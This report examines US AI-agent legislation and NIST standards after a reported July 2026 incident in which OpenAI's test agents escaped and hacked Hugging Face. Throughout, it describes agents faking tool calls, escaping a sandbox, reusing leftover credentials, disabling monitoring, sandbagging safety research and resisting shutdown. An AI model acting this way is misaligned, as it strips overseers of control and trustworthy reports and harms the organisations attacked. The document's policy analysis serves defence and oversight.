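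A tamper-resistant log is a record of an agent's actions that the agent can't change. One common method adds to each entry a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry and $H$ is the function that makes the fingerprint, or hash. If an intruder alters entry 50, its hash changes and entry 51 no longer matches. The intruder could recalculate every later hash, so the organisation must also keep a copy of a recent hash somewhere else.

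A chain of hashes proves that nobody edited the log, but an entry may have been false from the start. Some of OpenAI's agents faked tool calls in July, and the chain would have preserved the fakes. It therefore matters more who writes the log. The database that receives a request should record it in storage that the agent has no credentials for.

Revocation withdraws one agent's access, unlike an order to shut down a whole model, but it may not take effect immediately. If a system accepts a token for 60 minutes without checking back with the issuer, an agent that loses its authorisation one minute after receiving the token can keep using it for another 59 minutes. Five-minute tokens would limit the delay to five minutes but require 12 times as many renewals. Revocation also has to cover anything the agent has passed on, such as the leftover keys that let later agents into OpenAI's research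 cluster.

### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose a hospital runs 40 agents, and one of them drafts discharge letters. It can read one ward's records and save drafts to a folder. When it can't find a test result, it leaves a message in a comments field that other agents can read. An agent from the pharmacy's software supplier replies, and then the billing agent joins in.

The security team checks the inventory and finds the discharge and billing agents, with the names of the people responsible for them. The pharmacy agent isn't listed because it arrived in a software update, and its absence is reason enough to investigate. The team can see which agent wrote each message if the agents sign their messages, but not if they all post through a shared account.

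The discharge agent isn't allowed to change a prescription, but it can ask the pharmacy agent, which is allowed to, to do it. To prevent this, the hospital needs rules about which agents may instruct each other. Forty agents make 780 possible pairs, so the practical approach is to block instructions between all pairs and then allow the few that the hospital needs.

The team can use the logs to reconstruct the conversation and any orders that followed. Staff then revoke the discharge agent's access. The pharmacy agent may still be acting on the discharge agent's last message, so staff have to check its open orders too. Someone also has to write the discharge letters by hand.

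The problem is harder when no agent breaks a rule. The discharge agent can read clinical notes but can't send email, while the billing agent can email insurers but can't read clinical notes. If they can talk to each other, they can together email clinical notes to insurers, though each agent's own log may look normal. To catch this, the hospital would have to work out what its agents can do jointly, which a standard written for one agent at a time would miss. The bill could address this, because Gottheimer's office says organisations should be able to revoke an agent's "interactions" as well as its access, but NIST would have to decide whether that includes conversations between agents.

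### Which standards already exist

NIST could build on its existing work. Its main project on agent identity published a concept paper in February 2026, which received more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published for NIST on 27 October, sets out ten principles. Under these, each agent has its own identity that organisations can trace to whoever launched it, gets only minimal, temporary access, and leaves an audit trail it can't alter. NIST concedes that current technology does not yet meet all ten, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

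The project draws on industry standards, some of which are complete and widely used. OAuth 2.0 lets an application act for a user with limited permissions, and SPIFFE gives identities to pieces of software. Standards for consumer agents are less developed. @IT reports that FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys, is still in early discussions about how agents fit into its authentication system.

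On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that misbehave, aimed at companies that train or test them. They include single-use machines, internet access only to approved addresses, and drills for shutting agents down. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they also tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses "frequently", which is broadly what happened at OpenAI.

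The practices define a control incident as one in which "one or more" agents take significant uninstructed actions that undermine the operator's controls. This would cover the July attack, and the matching definition of a near miss would cover many of the warnings before it. However, an action caused by an attacker's hidden instructions counts as instructed. The hospital would therefore have an ordinary cybersecurity incident if a malicious letter prompted its discharge agent to contact the other agents, but a control incident if the agent did so on its own. Staff may not know for days which happened, so the first response should be the same in both cases.

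American agencies had already issued joint guidance on securing AI agents in May with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, though National Law Review calls the practices the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents. The joint guidance recommends introducing agents gradually and keeping human oversight, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. It also deals most directly with groups of agents, and S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own* describes its warning that one compromised agent can spread false information and malicious plans to others at machine speed.

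| Work | Status in early December 2026 | Agents acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance on securing agents (May) | Published | Yes, including how one compromised agent can affect others |
| Incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA (October) | Published | Yes, in the definition of an incident |
| NIST's ten identity principles (October) | Published, with a practical guide to follow | Indirectly, by tracing each agent and limiting what it can pass on |
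| NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, including agents (November) | Draft, open for comment until 18 December | Not mentioned in NIST's announcement |

NIST (2026) intends the catalogue to give later standards a common vocabulary.

None of these documents sets a test for whether separate agents will start cooperating without instructions. The incident practices come closest, but they mostly describe how to contain a group of agents once it misbehaves.

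### Three related bills

The AI INSIGHT Act, introduced on 18 November by Representative Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, would apply similar controls inside the government. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that it would require agencies to identify, monitor and control the agents on federal networks, with technical help from CISA. Van Epps said agencies would be able to limit each agent to the access its job requires and shut it off. The bill covers fewer organisations than the Stop Rogue AI Act but gives them a clearer duty.

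Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he released as a discussion draft in June, covers agents that shop, bank or post on social media for consumers. It would give people a right to use an agent of their choice on platforms with at least 50 million American customers. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC would evaluate the agent and could authorise independent bodies to certify it.

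Warner's draft is the only one of these bills that gives agents a duty of loyalty. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), an agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense or hand its authority to another agent without the user's specific consent. If that rule applied to hospitals, it would stop the hospital's chain of favours. A provider that repeatedly broke the rules could lose its registration, and the FTC could treat each affected user as a separate violation.

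The Stop Rogue AI Act would require real-time records, but users could tell an agent to delete them. This protects privacy, since a record of everything someone buys is sensitive, but it could hinder fraud investigations because the user may be the fraudster. The FTC could require providers to keep a minimal record of which agent acted and when, without purchase details.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) identifies a larger gap. Warner's draft assumes that agents enter a platform through a separate entry point, and it does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user. It would therefore do little for banks that can't tell whether a customer sent an agent. Dishonest operators would prefer the browser, where they would not have to register.

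The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced on 22 October, would have NIST convene AI companies and infrastructure operators to write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence, and publish them within a year of setting up the group. NIST would also work on preventing outsiders from using a model's answers to copy its abilities. According to MeriTalk, those standards must be published within a year of being established, but the bill sets no deadline for establishing them.

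| Bill | Who would have duties | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors, with voluntary standards for everyone else | A contractor might lose work |
| AI INSIGHT Act | Federal civilian agencies | Sponsors have described no penalty |
| AI AGENT Act (draft) | Providers of consumer agents, and large platforms | Loss of registration, and FTC enforcement |
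| AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST only | Nothing, because the standards are voluntary |

### Will the standards be out of date?

NIST took eight months to go from a concept paper to a list of ten principles, and it still hasn't finished a guide. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give it a year to do so. If the trend AISI reported in February continued, models would be able to complete hacking tasks almost six times as long at the end of that year as at the start.

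This objection applies more to hacking benchmarks than to most of these controls. An organisation needs to know which agents it has however capable they are, and an expired credential is useless to any agent. But how well the controls withstand attack does depend on the agents' capability. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in a supporting server, and an identity server or log store could have a flaw too. NIST should probably keep the principles stable and update the advice on protecting the controls far more often. The accounts of the bill mention only the first deadline, and none for updates.

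### Who gains from the bill?

Several of the bill's supporters sell related products. Palo Alto Networks sells network security, GoDaddy sells domain names, and Infoblox sells systems for managing the domain name system (DNS), which matches internet names to addresses. Infoblox's chief legal officer praised the bill for promoting DNS-based ways of finding agents. If NIST adopted that approach, Infoblox would be in a good position to sell products that use it.

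The company also asked for open standards that any vendor can use, which would make it easier for customers to switch. Advocacy groups with nothing to sell, such as the Alliance for Secure AI, support the bill. NIST would need advice from people who run large networks, many of whom work for vendors. The commercial interest justifies watching how NIST drafts the standards, but it is a weak reason to oppose having any. A sensible safeguard would be to check that a small hospital could comply using free software.

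### The laboratory's responsibility

The most serious objection is that the standards are for organisations that use agents, while the July attack began in a laboratory. Hugging Face could have kept a perfect inventory of its own agents and still been attacked, because the intruders were OpenAI's. Parnes (2026) similarly argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems, but this helps only victims who know whose agents are attacking them, and Hugging Face did not.

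Credentials with narrow permissions that expired quickly might still have slowed the agents' spread from one server to several clusters. OpenAI also operates agents, so it could adopt the standards itself, and the bill might push it to if it bid for new federal contracts. It is unclear whether the standards would then cover agents in its internal tests or only those it supplied to the government.

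Gottheimer and Lawler propose regulating laboratories separately. Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September, nine days after the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to MeriTalk. But that bill ties its reviews to release, so an agent running on an internal model could fall outside both bills. The October practices cover such agents, but they are voluntary.

Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders on 15 September that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that they asked for robust monitoring and independent oversight. Congress could partly meet that request by requiring any laboratory that sells AI to the government to follow the October practices in all its agent tests, including tests of models it does not plan to release.

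## Bills on shutdown, investigation and liability

Lawmakers hope that tests, audits and security standards will prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Some have also drafted bills for when prevention fails. These would let the government order a company to shut down a model, send in independent investigators, or make companies liable for what their agents do. California has already sued OpenAI under laws that predate the attack.

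### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would give CISA 90 days to write rules requiring large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or one suspicious account, and shut it down altogether.

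The rules would apply to companies that offer others access to a covered model and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A model is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. If computing became half as expensive, a developer could use twice as much and stay below that threshold. But CISA would have to update the definitions every year, and the state laws give no official that power.

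After consulting the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model if one of these "covered incidents" had occurred:

- the model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the model does something nobody intended that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million
- the model hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system
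- the developer or operator loses control, meaning that the model pursues a goal they did not intend

The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day.

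The FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order only when a catastrophe is imminent. Lieu's bill would allow an order only after an incident, but the incident need not have hurt anyone. For example, OpenAI's staff saw GPT-6 Astra do worse work on safety research without saying so, which arguably amounts to hiding an ability. A secretary with a grudge against a developer could find something similar at most laboratories, so the requirement that any order be proportionate matters a lot.

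The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the July attack may not qualify, as TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the government could argue that the agents had left that environment. But the bill attaches no such condition to "other structured testing". The exclusion would also affect the incident reports that companies would have to file within 15 days. Lieu could fix both problems by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the sandbox.

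### What an off switch needs, and where it fails

A commercial model runs as many copies on many servers, some of which may belong to cloud companies. To shut it down, the developer needs a current list of those servers and one control that reaches all of them. Even then, programs that the model's agents started on other machines would keep running, and other agents could use any keys those agents had left behind, as happened at OpenAI in July. A useful shutdown procedure therefore has to cancel the agents' credentials and stop the programs they started.

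AI agents must not be able to reach their own shutdown switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that capable models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that developers have caught models trying all three. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's report in October that agents in everyday use inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The safest design puts the switch on separate systems, with credentials that no agent holds.

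No switch works on a copy outside the developer's control. A thief, or an agent that escaped with the model's weights, would need expensive hardware to run a frontier model, which limits the danger somewhat. Open-weight models are a bigger problem, and the bill would not cover a company that only published weights without running the model for customers. Lieu seems to have in mind companies that keep their weights closed. In August he said Congress should pass the bill this year because "closed-weight models are already doing" unauthorised hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

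Someone also has to decide to use the switch, and OpenAI's staff chose not to stop the agents after the June alert.

Shutting down a widely used model would hurt the people who depend on it, so CISA would have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Customers, many of them abroad, would have no right to appeal. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch" after the White House restricted new models.

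The bill would mainly affect how developers design their systems, since a central control and a fallback version are much easier to build early than to add during an emergency. It does less to check that these work, requiring an audit after a shutdown order but no regular drill beforehand. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting models down would also arrive three months after the binding rules were due. CISA could solve both problems by putting drills into the rules.

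### Who should investigate

So far, AI companies have mostly investigated themselves, and OpenAI set the limits even for the outside reviewers it invited after the July attack. Governments can also learn of incidents long after they happen. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the Australian social services agency. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company learned of the break-in in August and told the government on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox.

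Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a permanent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms, with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board would have its own engineers and forensic experts, could subpoena witnesses, and would also study near misses. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says that people could report near misses voluntarily and anonymously, and that the board would have to publish its findings.

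The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Representatives Morgan Luttrell (R-Texas) and Ritchie Torres (D-New York), would put a similar board inside CISA. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the proposal to a series of technology outages. According to ExecutiveGov, the board could open a case only after a majority vote, using published criteria.

| | OpenAI's outside review | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE Act board |
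|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to examine | OpenAI | The board | The board, by majority vote |
| Access to evidence | What OpenAI provides | Subpoena | No subpoena power in ExecutiveGov's account |
| Independence | Outsiders working by invitation | Senate-confirmed members outside any regulator | Part of CISA |
| Effect on liability | Opponents can use what the company publishes | The board assigns no fault | Nobody is liable because of the findings |

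Subpoena power is the most important difference. An investigator with it could have demanded that OpenAI hand over the messages from May, the records of how it trained the research model, and anything that explains why the leading agents stopped on 12 July. Putting a board in CISA would also be awkward, because the board might have to examine CISA's own mistakes. Markey's board might not cover an attack on Hugging Face, because Johnson describes its remit as attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is arguably neither.

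Neither board could punish anyone, by design. American air crash investigators work in a similar way, and courts may not use their official reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Engineers are more likely to admit a mistake to someone who can't use it against them. OpenAI's public admissions, by contrast, have been held against it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Companies that see this may publish less next time, which would make an investigation board more important.

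The United States has tried a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021. The Washington Times (2024) reported that his administration wanted Congress to make the board permanent and give it subpoena power. Congress did not do so, and Democratic senators later asked the Department of Homeland Security to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

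### Making companies liable for their agents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, covers only intentional break-ins, so it fits badly when no person chose to attack. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not look to it for attacks like July's. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks the first company whose agents did this could offer the excuse that it had not known they could, but that no company can do so after the third or fourth case.

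Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk, it would apply parts of federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

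Recklessness normally means that a person ignored a risk they knew about, and it is unclear how a court would find it in software. Hawley's own description in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* is easier to apply because it refers to users who deploy agents recklessly.

The words "had reason to know" prevent a developer from protecting itself by never testing its model's hacking ability. Under this wording, ignorance is a poor defence for any frontier developer, because the published scores of similar models are enough warning. The developer's best protection would be proof that it had contained its agents.

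### What "reasonable safeguards" means

A court would probably start from the law of negligence, which asks what a careful company would have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $L$ is the size of the loss and $P$ is how much the precaution would reduce its probability. If monitoring every test run costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million break-in by five percentage points, the expected saving is $5 million, so leaving out the monitoring would be careless. Courts seldom do this calculation, and nobody knows $P$ for AI agents with any accuracy.

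Because of this uncertainty, an official standard could acquire legal force even if no law requires companies to follow it. Judges and juries often treat a recognised standard as evidence of what careful companies do. A prosecutor in a future case could ask why a laboratory had ignored NIST's October practices for containing agents. A hospital that ignored the voluntary standards in the Stop Rogue AI Act might have trouble defending itself after its agent broke into another network.

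Congress could explicitly link liability to security standards. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's. Under a similar rule for AI agents, developers would know exactly what to build, but many would build only that, even after models had learned to get around it.

Companies will also try to pass the cost of liability on to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider's new commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can shift the cost of a civil claim to a customer who has no control over how the provider trained the model, but they can't shift criminal guilt.

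### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by letting its agents into other people's systems and by misleading the public about how safely it tests models. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

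Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The June alert strongly supports this claim. He also cites OpenAI's statement to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Other laboratories did have incidents, but those incidents don't show that OpenAI was careful.

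The claim about misleading statements looks stronger than the nuisance claim. CBS News reports that OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, but its best monitoring was not running on the July tests. A nuisance is harder to prove when the attack directly harmed one company, so the state relies heavily on what could have happened. No court has ruled on either claim.

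The fines would be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, or $200,000 per defendant for 80 incidents. Even if the court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as a separate violation, the total would be $1.75 million per defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking a court order requiring the company to set up monitoring and secure test environments. Congress has not decided how AI laboratories must build their sandboxes, so a judge would be deciding this for OpenAI.

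### Liability or required testing?

Senators argued over the two approaches on 30 September, at a subcommittee hearing that Hawley chaired. He said AI agents are products, and that companies would take more care in training them if they had to pay for the damage. He and Senator Dick Durbin had proposed treating AI systems as products in an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act. The Democrats wanted compulsory standards and reviews, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Richard Blumenthal promoted S. 2938, the Energy Department testing bill he had written with Hawley, so the two disagree mainly about emphasis. Republicans such as Rick Scott and Joni Ernst opposed both approaches, fearing that the United States would fall behind China.

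Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that models increasingly recognise tests and may hide their intentions. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that Hobbhahn asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as an employee throughout development. Such evaluators could have examined OpenAI's research model before the July attack. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, said agents now do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail. He wanted companies to disclose more about incidents and about how well their safeguards work.

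Ohm proposed letting victims sue developers under the hacking law. He also proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for serious injuries and deaths. Hugging Face could have sued under the first proposal, but strict liability would not have applied because nobody was hurt.

A major advantage of liability over the testing bills is that it applies to any model that causes harm, regardless of its computing power or whether the company planned to sell it. But damages depend on the harm that actually happened. The July agents did little damage, so a lawsuit over it would cost OpenAI little, however much worse the attack could have been. A developer with $1 billion in assets also can't pay for a $50 billion catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest catastrophes. Victims also need to know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know for more than a week,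 and if agents from several companies had worked together, it might never have been able to prove who did what.

Unlike liability, required testing can find a danger before anyone is hurt, but it finds only the dangers that the test writers thought to look for, in the models that the law covers. Testing therefore makes most sense for rare catastrophes, and liability for more ordinary break-ins. The two would also support each other, because a test result is good evidence of what a developer knew.

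The argument resumed at a House hearing on 2 December, where Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require hacking tests before release, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that is wary of new regulation, wanted agencies to use existing law. But *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also traced the July attack to human decisions about sandboxes, credentials and supervision, and said the law can require companies to make such decisions with "reasonable care". To apply that phrase to a sandbox, a judge would need a written standard for what a careful laboratory does.
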